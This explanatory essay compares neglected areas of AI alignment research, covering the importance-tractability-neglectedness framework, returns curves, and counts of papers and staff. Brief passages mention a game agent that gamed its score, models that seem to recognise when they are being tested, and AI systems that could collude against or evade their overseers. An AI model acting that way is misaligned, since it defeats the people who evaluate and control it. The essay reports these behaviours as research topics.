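# Which neglected part of AI alignment research most deserves more effort, and how neglect is assessed

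## The question and the terms needed to answer it

AI alignment research is the attempt to get AI systems to pursue what people want, or what they ought to want. Some researchers study the inner workings of models, others devise training methods or prove theorems about idealised agents, and a few ask which values an AI system should have. Nobody can fund or work on all of this, so both a foundation with $10 million for alignment research and a mathematician entering the field straight after a doctorate have to choose among these areas.

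Both are likely to hear an argument from neglect, that they should choose areas where few people work because the easier gains are still there. The argument is plausible, but acting on it requires evidence about which areas are neglected. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), a classification of papers from three large machine-learning conferences, divides safety research into 17 subdomains of very unequal size. Conference papers reflect only part of the effort, though, and better records are hard to find. *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen* (2026) proposes a public database of how many people work on each safety intervention, and for how much of their time, because its writer could not find one.

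### Alignment, safety and the alignment target

In its narrow sense, alignment means getting an AI system to do what a particular person or institution wants. Critch, an AI researcher who reviewed ten research areas in 2020, considers this the usual technical meaning and divides it into two kinds. A system has intent alignment if it tries to do what the person or institution wants, and impact alignment if it succeeds. A translation program that tries to translate a contract faithfully but gets a clause wrong has only intent alignment.

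The wide sense also covers what a system ought to do when its user wants something harmful, or when many people want different things. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, give the example of a model that faithfully serves one person's wish to win votes for a party. Under competitive pressure, it might produce campaigns so persuasive that they damage public debate. The model would be aligned in the narrow sense but, in most people's view, not in the wide one. Klingefjord and colleagues think most alignment research aims at the narrow goal, on the reasoning that this will avert the worst catastrophes. From here on, "alignment" without a qualifier has the wide sense.

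Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, warn that the literature contains incompatible definitions. They add that current research mostly concerns behaviour because scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have.

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from AI, and alignment is one part of it. Safety covers both self-driving cars and hypothetical superintelligent machines. It also includes protection against criminals who misuse a perfectly obedient model, which narrow alignment does not provide.

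A normative question is about what people ought to do or value, rather than what is the case. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides the alignment problem into a technical part, which is how to build values or principles into a system so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which is what those values or principles should be. Gabriel argues that data about human choices cannot by themselves settle the normative part, because people can be mistaken in what they do and believe. Someone who trains a system on human behaviour must still decide whose behaviour to use, and whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical.

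A system's alignment target is the values, instructions or procedure it should follow. Gabriel's candidates are literal instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These can differ even in a simple case. Designers wanted an agent to finish the race in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, but they trained it to maximise its score, and it went round in circles collecting points and never finished. Klingefjord and colleagues use "alignment target" more strictly, for a data structure that engineers can turn into a training objective. By that standard, a theory of justice is not a target until someone has put it into a form that a training process can use.

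*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) distinguishes the normative problem from the epistemic problem of finding out what people actually want and what an action will lead to, and from the dynamic problem that the target of alignment changes as norms do. An opinion survey can help with the epistemic and dynamic problems, but it cannot settle the normative question of whose answers should count. Engineers draw a related distinction between verification, checking that a system meets its specification, and validation, checking that the specification serves the people it is for. Normative questions about AI arise in validation, so a system could pass every verification test while those questions remain unanswered.

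### The research areas

Interpretability researchers explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, for instance by locating the pattern of activity that goes with a concept such as deception. Alignment training changes the behaviour. In one standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid raters compare a model's answers. Engineers train a second model to predict the raters' preferences, then train the main model to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

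Raters cannot do this for work they are unable to judge. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose output is too long or difficult for people to check unaided. In one proposal, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Evaluations are tests of what models can do and how they tend to behave. Nearly all developers test their models' capabilities, according to Casper and Mindermann, but the rigour varies widely, and some models now show signs of recognising when they are being tested.

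Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents, goals and decisions are. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)* lists decision theory and bounded rationality (how an agent with limited time and computing power should reason) among its topics. Multi-agent safety concerns what happens when many AI systems interact, including conflict, failed coordination and collusion against the people overseeing them. These failures can occur even when each system, taken alone, does what its owner wants.

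AI welfare researchers ask whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally, and how people should treat them if so. Work on values and philosophy covers the choice of an alignment target, fair ways of settling disagreement about it, and metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. In one practical project, Klingefjord and colleagues had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about what mattered to them in contexts such as advice on abortion, then asked participants which of two values was wiser in a given context. They used the answers to build a "moral graph", which ranks the values that participants judged wiser above the others. They intend it as a target for training language models, so the project also belongs partly to alignment training. Such overlaps are common, so anyone who counts the people in an area has to decide how to count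 those whose work spans more than one.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The usual terms for comparing such areas come from charity evaluation. In the early 2010s, GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities, started a project called GiveWell Labs to work out which causes a large donor should support. The project later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety research.

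An early list of what makes a good cause, now titled Open Philanthropy's *Strategic Cause Selection*, included a shortage of other strong philanthropic actors. It mentioned a philanthropist who stayed out of global health because the Gates Foundation was probably finding most of the best opportunities, leaving worse ones for others. The list accepted this reasoning only in part, since excellent results from existing funders can also indicate room for more. Karnofsky (2012), in *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*, condensed the approach to "potential impact" combined with "underinvestment by other philanthropists". Of 82 foundations the team had examined, two worked on nuclear proliferation, one on biological threats, and none on any other global catastrophic risk except climate change.

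By May 2014, Karnofsky was using three criteria in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*. He asked how much humanitarian benefit a policy victory would bring (importance), how likely a victory was (tractability), and how much of the existing advocacy already pushed for similar goals (crowdedness). He did not claim that these assessments were precise. On importance, he thought the team could distinguish enormously important, reasonably important and unimportant policy areas, but could say little more with confidence.

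Later that year, Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford arrived at the same three factors from a different starting point. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) estimates the value of research when nobody knows how hard the problem is. The resulting formula multiplies benefit by tractability and divides by the resources invested so far, which closely matches the informal criteria. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce those criteria, and took the match as some evidence that they were sound.

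The framework then spread through effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation within that movement, states the factors as three questions in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. How good would it be to solve the problem? If people doubled the resources going into it, what fraction of the problem would they solve? How many resources already go into it? The factors have also had other names. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, importance has been called "scale", tractability "solvability", and neglectedness "uncrowdedness".

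The definitions used here are close to those of 80,000 Hours. Importance is how much better things would be if researchers solved an area's problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in effort would solve. Karnofsky used the term slightly differently in 2014, to refer to the chances of a political victory. Neglectedness is how little effort an area receives, measured in people, money or output.

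These questions were meant for choosing between causes as different as global health and criminal justice. 80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference* also recommends them to people who have already chosen a cause and want to compare projects within it, such as research on malaria and HIV. Choosing between interpretability and agent foundations is likewise a choice within a single cause.

### Crowding, underfunding and the next unit of effort

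People discussing neglected areas tend to conflate three questions: which area is the least crowded, which is the most underfunded relative to its importance, and where the next unit of effort would do the most good. The same area could be the answer to all three, but there is no reason to expect that.

Measuring how crowded a cause is requires choosing what to count. Karnofsky noticed that a cause can get a lot of attention, money from interest groups or money from philanthropists without getting the others, and that it can have a great deal of academic research but hardly any think-tank work. Similarly, an alignment area could have hundreds of university papers and almost no staff at AI companies. A low count may also have a good explanation. Few serious researchers work on perpetual motion machines, Cotton-Barratt's example of a problem with almost no chance of a solution.

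Whether a field is underfunded depends partly on how serious its problem is. According to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025), cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis and attracts about 100 times as much research money, which works out to about twelve times as much per death. That is good evidence of an imbalance, but it doesn't show what another $10 million for tuberculosis research would achieve, which depends on whether capable teams have promising projects that lack money.

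Marginal value is the good done by the next unit of effort, as opposed to the average value of the units already spent. It can be low even in an underfunded field. 80,000 Hours estimates that ageing lies behind almost two thirds of ill health worldwide, and only a tiny number of institutes try to prevent its physical causes. But many scientists think the problem is very hard, so another institute might achieve little. Conversely, Coefficient Giving reports finding valuable grants in crowded fields when the problem was important enough. Over the past decade, it has come to give importance significantly more weight than the other two criteria.

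The question here is where the next unit of effort does the most good, which is what a funder or researcher needs to know. Counts of people and estimates of underfunding are evidence for an answer.

The size of the unit of effort matters too. One researcher's year of full-time work will leave most areas much as they were, while ten million dollars can transform a small field. Philanthropists gave about $10–15 million a year to the whole problem of lead poisoning before Coefficient Giving launched its fund against it in 2024, and the fund spent $42 million in its first year. A donor on that scale has to consider what the last million would achieve as well as the first. A researcher has to consider personal fit, because a gifted experimentalist may be of little use in a philosophical area, however badly it needs people.

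### The competing answers

Work on normative and philosophical questions is one candidate for the neglected area that most deserves more effort. In an older overview of machine-learning safety, Hendrycks and a co-author called both moral decision-making and power-averseness (an AI system's disposition not to seek power) "extremely neglected". MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, argues more broadly for theory, on the grounds that the hardest problems may need foundational work in mathematics and philosophy. Its theory track includes agent foundations and AI welfare.

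Critch favours areas that involve many humans, because he thinks importance and neglect both tend to rise with social complexity. His examples include computational social choice (the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision), where many humans deal with a single AI system, and accountability, where there are also many AI systems. Großmann's paper similarly focuses on the risks that emerge when humans, institutions and AI systems interact, which aligning each system individually may not address.

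The closest thing to an official list is Casper and Mindermann's, to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. It includes misuse, the safety of models that anyone can download, and systems that resist oversight or undermine control. Disagreement over values falls under "pluralistic and legal alignment", a single topic in the section on specifying what a system should do.

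## How neglect bears on the value of one more researcher

The argument from neglect is that a newcomer to an area with ten researchers should find better problems left to work on than a newcomer to an area with a hundred. The size of the difference depends on how fast the value of each additional researcher falls as an area grows.

### From three factors to marginal value

In *Prospecting for Gold*, a 2016 talk, Cotton-Barratt wrote the value of a little extra work as a product of three terms. For one more researcher, it reads:

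good done per extra researcher = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort ÷ extra researcher)

The bracketed terms are, in order, importance, tractability and neglectedness. "Share of problem solved" and "proportional increase in effort" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel. This leaves the good done per extra researcher, which is the marginal value. Cotton-Barratt calls splitting the value this way mathematically trivial, but defends it because the separate terms are easier to interpret and measure than the whole.

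In a made-up example, one area has 10 researchers and another has 100. Solving either area's problem completely would be worth 1,000 units of good, so each percentage point is worth 10. In both areas, 10% more effort would solve another 1% of the problem. A newcomer to the smaller area would increase its effort by 10%, solve 1% of its problem and do 10 units of good. In the larger area, the same person would increase effort by 1%, solve 0.1% of the problem and do 1 unit of good.

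80,000 Hours converts the three factors into scores so that people can add them instead of multiplying. Two points stand for a factor of ten, so a problem with 10 full-time staff gets 10 points for neglectedness and one with 100 gets 8. Because all the scores are rough, the organisation is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the totals differ by at least four points. By that standard, a tenfold difference in headcount, worth two points, is too small to settle a comparison even when everything else looks equal.

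### Logarithmic returns

The example relies on the assumption that the same proportional increase in effort solves the same share of the problem in a small area as in a large one. This is true if returns are logarithmic, meaning every doubling of effort adds the same amount of progress. Adding 10 researchers to an area with 10 then achieves as much as adding 100 to an area with 100.

*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) gives the derivation. Let I be importance, T tractability and E the effort so far. Under logarithmic returns,

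total value = I × T × log E

The slope of log E is 1/E, so the value of the next unit of effort is

marginal value = I × T ÷ E

Neglectedness is the 1/E in this formula. An evaluator who knows I and E but is unsure about tractability (T) can use the probability-weighted average of its possible values. If T is equally likely to be 0.1 or almost zero, that average is about 0.05.

Cotton-Barratt gives two reasons to expect returns of roughly this shape. One applies to a single problem when researchers may have no idea whether solving it will take twice the work done so far or a million times as much. If they consider each order of magnitude in that range equally likely, then each doubling of total effort has the same chance of reaching the solution.

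The other applies to a whole field. Cotton-Barratt imagines many separate problems whose difficulty varies by several orders of magnitude and isn't strongly linked to how much good solving them does. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each doubling of effort solves about as many problems as the last. This roughly holds even if they can't tell which problems are easy and work on all of them at once. In one of his spreadsheet models, 100 equally valuable problems each take 5% more work than the one before. If returns were logarithmic, an extra unit of work would be worth a fifth as much after 1,000 units as after 200. In the spreadsheet, it was worth about a quarter as much.

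He also says the approximation can break down when one discovery is worth far more than all the others, or when a field is near its beginning or end. An alignment area with ten people may well be near its beginning, so the formula is least reliable for the areas that look most neglected.

Which effort to count also depends on whether there are other funders. In Cotton-Barratt's simplest model, which has a single funder, E is all the work anyone has ever done on the problem. When Cotton-Barratt adds other funders who carry on regardless of what the newcomer does, current annual effort replaces that total. This is because an extra researcher-year makes the solution arrive sooner, by a tenth of a year if ten people are at work when it comes, or by a hundredth if a hundred are.

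For quick estimates, he recommends putting annual benefit and annual spending into the formula. He tried this on nuclear fusion, assuming $5 billion of annual spending, $1,000 billion of annual benefit, and an even chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. The result was about $22 of benefit for each extra dollar. He thought the modelling assumptions would usually make the estimate off by no more than a factor of two or three.

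When effort grows at a steady rate, total effort to date and annual effort rise together, so it makes little difference which one an evaluator uses to track an area. But when an area shrinks, annual effort falls while total effort keeps rising. If ten people work today on a question that fifty people worked on a decade ago, today's headcount makes the area look less explored than it is.

### Other returns curves

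Returns need not be logarithmic, and the smaller area's advantage depends heavily on the shape of the returns curve. The table again compares areas of 10 and 100 researchers. Their problems are equally important and share the same returns curve, so the areas differ only in size. The units of progress change from row to row, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Returns | Progress from effort E | Added by the 11th researcher | Added by the 101st researcher | Result |
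|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | log E | 0.095 | 0.010 | Smaller area better by about 10 times |
| Square-root | √E | 0.154 | 0.050 | Smaller area better by about 3 times |
| Linear | E | 1 | 1 | No difference |
| Increasing | E² | 21 | 201 | Larger area better by about 10 times |
| Minimum team of 15 | zero up to 15, then log (E ÷ 15) | 0 | 0.010 | Larger area better |

Square-root returns still diminish, but more slowly. Under linear returns, each researcher adds as much as the last, no matter how many there already are, as when volunteers clear litter from a long beach.

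These results are consistent with the three-factor formula, in which a tenfold difference in headcount always produces a tenfold difference in neglectedness, because tractability changes too. Under linear returns, a 10% increase in headcount adds one person to the smaller area and ten to the larger one, so it solves ten times as much of the larger area's problem. The larger area's higher tractability exactly offsets its lower neglectedness. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, find it counterintuitive that a problem should become more tractable just because more people work on it. The formula is correct as long as the evaluator measures tractability at each area's present size. Many people instead think of tractability as a fixed property of the problem, which is right only for logarithmic returns.

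The answer for a large donor differs from the answer for a single researcher. Under logarithmic returns, ten new people in the smaller area achieve about seven times as much as ten in the larger one, but once the smaller area has gained 90 people, the two are the same size and there is no reason to prefer either. Cotton-Barratt's talk gives a similar case of two gold deposits, one small and easy to dig, the other large and harder. The first miner should go to the small deposit and the next ten to the large one. Cotton-Barratt therefore separates marginal priority, which matters to individuals and small groups, from absolute priority, which concerns how much the world should spend on a problem in total.

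When work requires a minimum team size, the better area for a single researcher to join can differ from the better area for a donor to fund. Suppose the smaller area has ten people and its work needs at least 15. An eleventh person would add nothing, so a lone researcher should join the larger area. A donor who can pay for ten people at once would bring the smaller area to 20 and get about three times as much progress there as from adding ten people to the larger area.

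Such minimums can arise because new areas have set-up costs. The EA Forum's entry on neglectedness notes that, because of these costs, the usual link between neglect and value may not hold when hardly anyone works on a problem. *A cause can be too neglected* (2020) recommends asking how much good an area could do once it is set up and has more resources. Minimums can also arise when a problem includes routine work that nobody can skip. The Global Priorities Project considered a task that combines a part of unknown difficulty with a routine part needing 1,000 units of work. Nobody can finish it with fewer than 1,000 units, so early returns do not even roughly follow a logarithm.

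Donny Feng, in a post on the EA Forum, thinks most returns in practice follow an S-shaped curve, with progress slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Feng says returns may rise for a while because some interventions become more useful as more people adopt them, some need a large investment before they produce anything, and people get better with practice. Feng's main example is solar power. Investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025, but solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity, and Feng argues that further spending continues to cut costs and build up the industries around it. This is good evidence that a crowded field can have plenty of valuable work left, but it doesn't show that the next dollar would do more good in solar than in a less popular technology such as geothermal power.

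80,000 Hours thinks that returns usually diminish for whole problems, though they can sometimes increase. It thinks increasing returns are more likely within organisations, and possibly at very small scales within a problem. An alignment area with a handful of people is about the size of one small organisation, so it could well have increasing returns.

### Whether neglectedness needs its own score

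In everyday speech, a problem is tractable if it is easy to make progress on. Someone judging an area's tractability in that sense will look at the problems open to a newcomer, and in an area with few researchers, many of those may be easy. The judgement then already includes the effect of neglect. In the invented example, an evaluator might notice that newcomers progress ten times faster in the smaller area, rate it ten times as tractable, and then multiply by ten again because of its smaller headcount. The smaller area would seem 100 times better when it is only ten times better. 80,000 Hours adopted its quantitative definitions partly to avoid double counting.

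John Halstead proposes treating neglectedness as one of the things that determine tractability. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*, a chapter from Michael Plant's doctoral thesis, discusses this view and defends the three factors. Halstead's approach fits a definition of tractability as the share of a problem that one extra researcher would solve. Importance multiplied by tractability is then already the marginal value. Headcount, like political opposition, is useful evidence about tractability, but it isn't a separate factor to multiply by.

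Plant argues in defence that, when returns diminish, an evaluator needs to know three things: how much good a full solution would do, how progress depends on effort, and how much effort the problem already receives. The second gives the curve of progress against effort, and the third gives the problem's present position on it. Plant agrees that the first two are enough under constant returns, because the position then doesn't matter. Halstead also needs the present position to estimate how much one extra researcher would solve, so the two approaches should give the same answer if people apply them carefully. Halstead's is harder to misuse, because an evaluator who doesn't know the shape of the curve can give less weight to the number of people already working on the problem.

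Some critics would stop scoring neglect and ask only how important an area is and what the next person could achieve there. This is good advice for a funder with a detailed proposal, because the proposal names the team, the experiment and the cost, and a count of everyone else in the area adds little. Plant partly agrees. He argues that once we set aside problems that are hopeless, trivial or already solved, ranking the rest means ranking the best solutions we know of. In alignment, "philosophy deserves more effort than interpretability" would then mean that the best philosophical projects anyone has proposed beat the best interpretability projects.

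A student choosing a field has no list of projects to compare, so the number of people already working in a field is some evidence about what is left to find. It is also some evidence of whether somebody else would soon do the same work, which is easy to leave out when estimating how well a project would go.

The essay *Against neglectedness* objects to the factorisation itself. It argues that because the middle terms cancel, they are no more informative than multiplying and dividing by the number of dragons in a fantasy novel. Cotton-Barratt's defence answers this, since the terms involve quantities people can work with: they can count researchers and guess what doubling the number would do. The essay's objection is stronger for areas where nobody works, because one person is an infinite proportional increase over zero and the formula gives no usable answer. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming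 that every problem receives at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

The essay also objects that some problems, such as developing a vaccine, yield almost nothing until someone solves them. It suggests that making advanced AI safe may be one of these, if even a small design error could be disastrous. The essay assumes that the solution takes a fixed amount of work, so every hour counts equally. But researchers seldom know that amount in advance. If it could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, the chance that the next year of work completes the solution falls as effort accumulates, so expected returns still diminish. Even if the amount is known, an extra person would bring the finish forward by more in a small team than in a large one. This matters only if an earlier solution is worth more and the small team would finish in time to be useful.

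A more damaging problem is that diminishing returns only compare later work in an area with earlier work in the same area. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that they do not guarantee that one more researcher will achieve more in the more neglected of two areas. Suppose one area has 100 researchers and another has 10. Returns are logarithmic in both, but doubling the effort solves 20 times as much of the larger area's problem. The 101st researcher in the larger area then achieves twice as much as the 11th in the smaller one. *Against neglectedness* adds that returns should fall more slowly in bigger problems, because they contain more easy pieces. Its example is that building a robust system of global governance involves vastly more work than eliminating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. A large headcount may partly reflect the size of the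 problem, in which case it is weaker evidence that the easy work has been done.

MacAskill and colleagues propose a replacement that makes no assumption about the shape of returns. They multiply the average progress per unit of work over the whole problem by "leverage", the ratio of progress at the current margin to that average. If a problem needs 1,000 researcher-years in all, the average year solves 0.1% of it. If the next year would solve 0.5%, leverage is 5, and easy gains are still available. Under linear returns, leverage is always 1, however many people have joined. High leverage is a form of neglect, but it can occur in a well-staffed area whose researchers have overlooked something easy. Calculating leverage requires an estimate of the total work, and nobody knows how many researcher-years it would take to settle what an AI system should value.

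All these formulas treat researchers as interchangeable. *Against neglectedness* objects that a few unusual people solve a disproportionate share of problems, so we should compare particular people in particular areas. 80,000 Hours replied in the comments that its framework already includes personal fit, which can change a comparison by a factor of up to 100, ten times the smaller area's advantage in the example.

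An area can be well funded and still short of researchers, because money and people are not interchangeable. One comment on the essay proposes measuring effective resources as the square root of funding multiplied by the square root of talent. Under this measure, if funding quadruples and the number of people stays the same, each additional person adds twice as much to effective resources.

### How much tractability varies

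Counting researchers is easier than estimating tractability, so headcounts would be a better guide if tractability differed little between areas. One argument suggests that the differences are limited. Suppose one more doubling of effort has a 10% chance of solving a typical problem. No problem can be more than ten times as tractable as that, because the chance can't exceed 100%. A problem ten times less tractable would have a 1% chance per doubling. After ten doublings, which multiply effort by about a thousand, the chance of a solution would still be only about 10%. Few solvable problems seem that hard, so the tractability of most problems worth considering should differ by no more than a factor of 100.

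Cotton-Barratt's model supports this. In it, tractability is the probability of success by the time total effort has grown by some factor, divided by the natural logarithm of that factor. If there is an even chance of success by the time effort has grown tenfold, tractability is about 0.22. If an even chance requires a millionfold increase, it is about 0.04. A 100,000-fold disagreement about the total effort needed therefore changes the estimate by a factor of only about six.

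The logarithm does not help with problems that may have no solution, such as perpetual motion, or that clearly have none within reach, such as sending people to other stars. Cotton-Barratt adds a separate term for each case, and either term can bring tractability close to zero. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2017 that doubling resources might reduce the damage from an easy problem by 10% to 100%, but solve only another 1% of a slow one. Those figures span the same factor of 100, but the organisation's scoring table continues down to 0.01% per doubling, which extends the range to a factor of 10,000.

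Some philosophical questions about AI could belong near the bottom of that table. Cotton-Barratt lists writing down a concrete description of human values as a problem of unknown difficulty, alongside building an economical fusion reactor. Fusion engineers agree on what a working reactor would do, but when people have no agreed method for answering a question or recognising a correct answer, they have less reason to assume that a thousand times the effort would give even a 10% chance of success.

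Cotton-Barratt's talk describes estimates for many health interventions in developing countries, in which the best group was about 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. This spread is not a counterexample to the narrow range, because the estimates measure good done per dollar, which mixes tractability with importance and neglect, and they compare individual interventions rather than whole problems. It is some evidence, though, that choosing the right project within an area can matter more than choosing the right area.

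Even if the narrow range of tractability is right, headcount is only limited evidence for choosing between areas. Ten times lower tractability cancels a tenfold advantage in neglect, and the difference between a 10% and a 1% chance per doubling is well within the range. Someone who knows only the headcounts of two equally important areas would need one to be more than 100 times smaller than the other to be confident that it is the better choice.

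### Why an area is empty

People choose research areas partly by how promising they look, so unpromising areas tend to stay small. A low headcount is therefore evidence of low tractability as well as of untouched opportunities. An area may be empty because able people looked at it, found no way to make progress and left.

How much this matters depends on how well researchers can tell good areas from bad ones. Suppose half of areas are fertile and half are hopeless, and that fertile areas are otherwise alike. Suppose 20% of the fertile areas and 80% of the hopeless ones stay at 10 researchers, while the rest grow to 100. An area with 10 researchers then has a 20% chance of being fertile, and an area with 100 has an 80% chance. Under logarithmic returns, the next researcher achieves ten times as much in a fertile area of 10 as in a fertile area of 100. After accounting for the chances of fertility,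 the smaller area's expected advantage falls to 2.5 times. If researchers were better judges, so that 5% of fertile areas and 95% of hopeless ones stayed small, the next researcher's expected achievement would be about twice as high in the larger area.

*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (2025) accepts that importance, tractability and neglectedness are not independent, but says the effect of this is somewhat overstated. For that to be true in alignment research, researchers must either be poor judges of which areas are promising or choose their areas for other reasons.

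*Against neglectedness* looked through Wikipedia's list of animal charities based in the UK and found that four out of 76 appeared to focus on factory farming, which its author considers by far the most important near-term issue in the field. If that judgement is right, this is some evidence that donors and charity workers often do not go where they would do the most good. If alignment researchers are similar, an empty area is weaker evidence of hopelessness than it first appears. A crowded area is also weaker evidence that the best opportunities have gone, because the people there may not have looked for them.

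80,000 Hours says neglect is a good sign only if others are neglecting the problem for bad reasons. Expecting research on ageing to be difficult is a good reason to neglect it. A bad reason, in the organisation's view, is that most people don't care about those who would benefit, such as future generations. Someone who cares about them ten times as much as the average person should expect to do about ten times as much good, by their own standards, by working to help those people. This argument doesn't depend on how difficult the problem is, but it will persuade only people who share the values.

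The organisation also suggests checking whether there is a reason why markets, governments and other people trying to do good would all leave the problem alone. Another check is whether the area is new or lies between two academic disciplines, where universities are most likely to overlook it. A topic between moral philosophy and machine learning could have no researchers because neither department hires people to work on it, whether or not it is tractable. Feng adds that an area with little funding may lack projects that could use more, in which case adding people would achieve little.

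The history of an area helps to separate these explanations. If several strong researchers spent years on a question, published what they tried, and then left, that is considerable evidence against working on it, unless a newcomer has a method or tool that they lacked. If nobody has made a serious attempt, the small number of researchers is much weaker evidence that the question is hard. 80,000 Hours points out that a first attempt also provides useful information, since a problem nobody has tried could turn out to be easier than people think. A funder could pay one researcher for a year to find out, then decide whether to pay for ten.

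## Counting the papers, people and money in each area

Nobody records how many hours go into each alignment area, so every available measure of effort is a substitute, such as a count of researchers, papers or grants. Estimates of how much larger one area is than another can differ by a factor of ten or more depending on which count is used.

### Conference papers

The 2026 classification of machine-learning research covered all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model used titles and abstracts to sort the papers into four classes: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers, before that year's NeurIPS). Three quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 or 2026, so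 the cumulative count of safety papers mostly reflects recent work.

The model then sorted the safety papers into 17 subdomains. Interpretability had the most, with 657, followed by alignment training with 457. Adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model) had 298, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) had 286. Only 55 papers were on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Agent foundations had 27, control (the design of safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get round them) had nine, and AI welfare had two.

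Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, made a similar count of 69,290 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences, including three on language processing and three on ethics. One model screened the papers, and a second checked the candidates more closely and removed those in which safety was only a minor topic. That left 2,182 safety papers, including 34 from 2020 and 1,282 from 2025. The 2025 papers were 6.4% of all papers accepted that year, close to the 6.1% in the other classification.

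The two counts also agree that interpretability is the largest area and that AI welfare has almost no papers. They differ more on the small areas in between. Silva has 11 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations where the other count has 55, and two on control where the other has nine. Some of the difference comes from the choice of years and conferences, and the rest from definitions and judgement calls. To test the labels, Silva had a model from another developer repeat the work on a sample, and the two models chose the same broad group of subdomains for about 85% of papers. That is reliable enough to show that interpretability has many times more papers than agent foundations, but not to rank areas with ten or twenty papers each, where a handful of doubtful labels can change the order.

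Both counts leave out rejected papers, workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety work. As a result, they probably understate conceptual work more than experimental work. Silva found that 94% of the accepted safety papers relied on automated metrics, such as benchmark scores, and that about 1% studied people. Researchers can easily report such scores for a new attack on chatbots, but not for an argument about what it means for a machine to have goals. Accepted papers can't show how large the difference is, because they don't include work that reviewers rejected or researchers never submitted.

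An area's share of papers can also mislead. Agent foundations had six safety papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025, but its share fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the rest of the field grew so much. Silva concludes that the area almost disappeared, which is true of its share but not of its number of papers. Someone judging neglectedness should look at the number of papers.

The three-conference classification also covered who writes the papers. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers with available full text had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder. MATS led the most papers, with 48, followed by Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The companies rank higher if a paper counts for every organisation with a co-author on it. Google DeepMind then has 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Company researchers often join or mentor projects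 that outsiders lead, so whether industry or academia seems to do more depends on how papers are credited. Neither ranking includes research that companies don't publish.

Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the growth has come from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations, so counting the staff of those organisations misses many of the people who write safety papers.

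### Staff at safety organisations

Headcounts usually use full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full time or several part-time workers whose hours add up to the same amount. In the most detailed headcount, from 2025, the field had about 600 FTEs in technical safety research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The same person's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. For the 2025 count, they searched for organisations with the help of an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff worked on safety. The technical list has 70 entries, each with a founding year, a category and a number of FTEs.

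Commenters objected that this measures how many people work at AI safety organisations rather than how many work on AI safety. One academic wrote that a lot of technical safety research happens in universities under other names, and suggested also looking at Chinese research institutes and "responsible AI" centres in the United States. The compiler agreed, and gave the example of a researcher who is missing from the list because they split their time between general benchmarks and new alignment methods.

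Some counts are also too high. The non-technical list credits the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge with 25 FTEs, but someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of them did work relevant to governing transformative AI. The academic expected undercounting to outweigh this.

Publication records support the academic's point. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) covers safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It identifies 9,634 authors whose papers were purely about safety, of whom 1,233 had written at least two. Even the smaller group is about twice the size of the technical headcount. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Roytburg and Miller define safety broadly and a doctoral student with two robustness papers in six years is far from a full-time safety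 researcher. But a list of 70 organisations clearly leaves out many people who do some of this work.

The list probably omits more people in some areas than in others. Universities publish heavily on interpretability and robustness, so many researchers in those areas are probably missing. A few specialised organisations do most of the evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and a search for safety organisations is more likely to find them.

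A third of the active technical staff, about 210 FTEs, are listed under "miscellaneous technical AI safety research", including all 30 FTEs at Google DeepMind and 20 at MATS. The compiler used this category for empirical work such as scalable oversight and robustness, and for organisations whose research is too varied for any other category. Anyone who uses the list to compare research areas has to leave these people out. The list also includes Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in another. The duplication barely affects the total, but even the smaller entry is larger than the eight FTEs in agent foundations.

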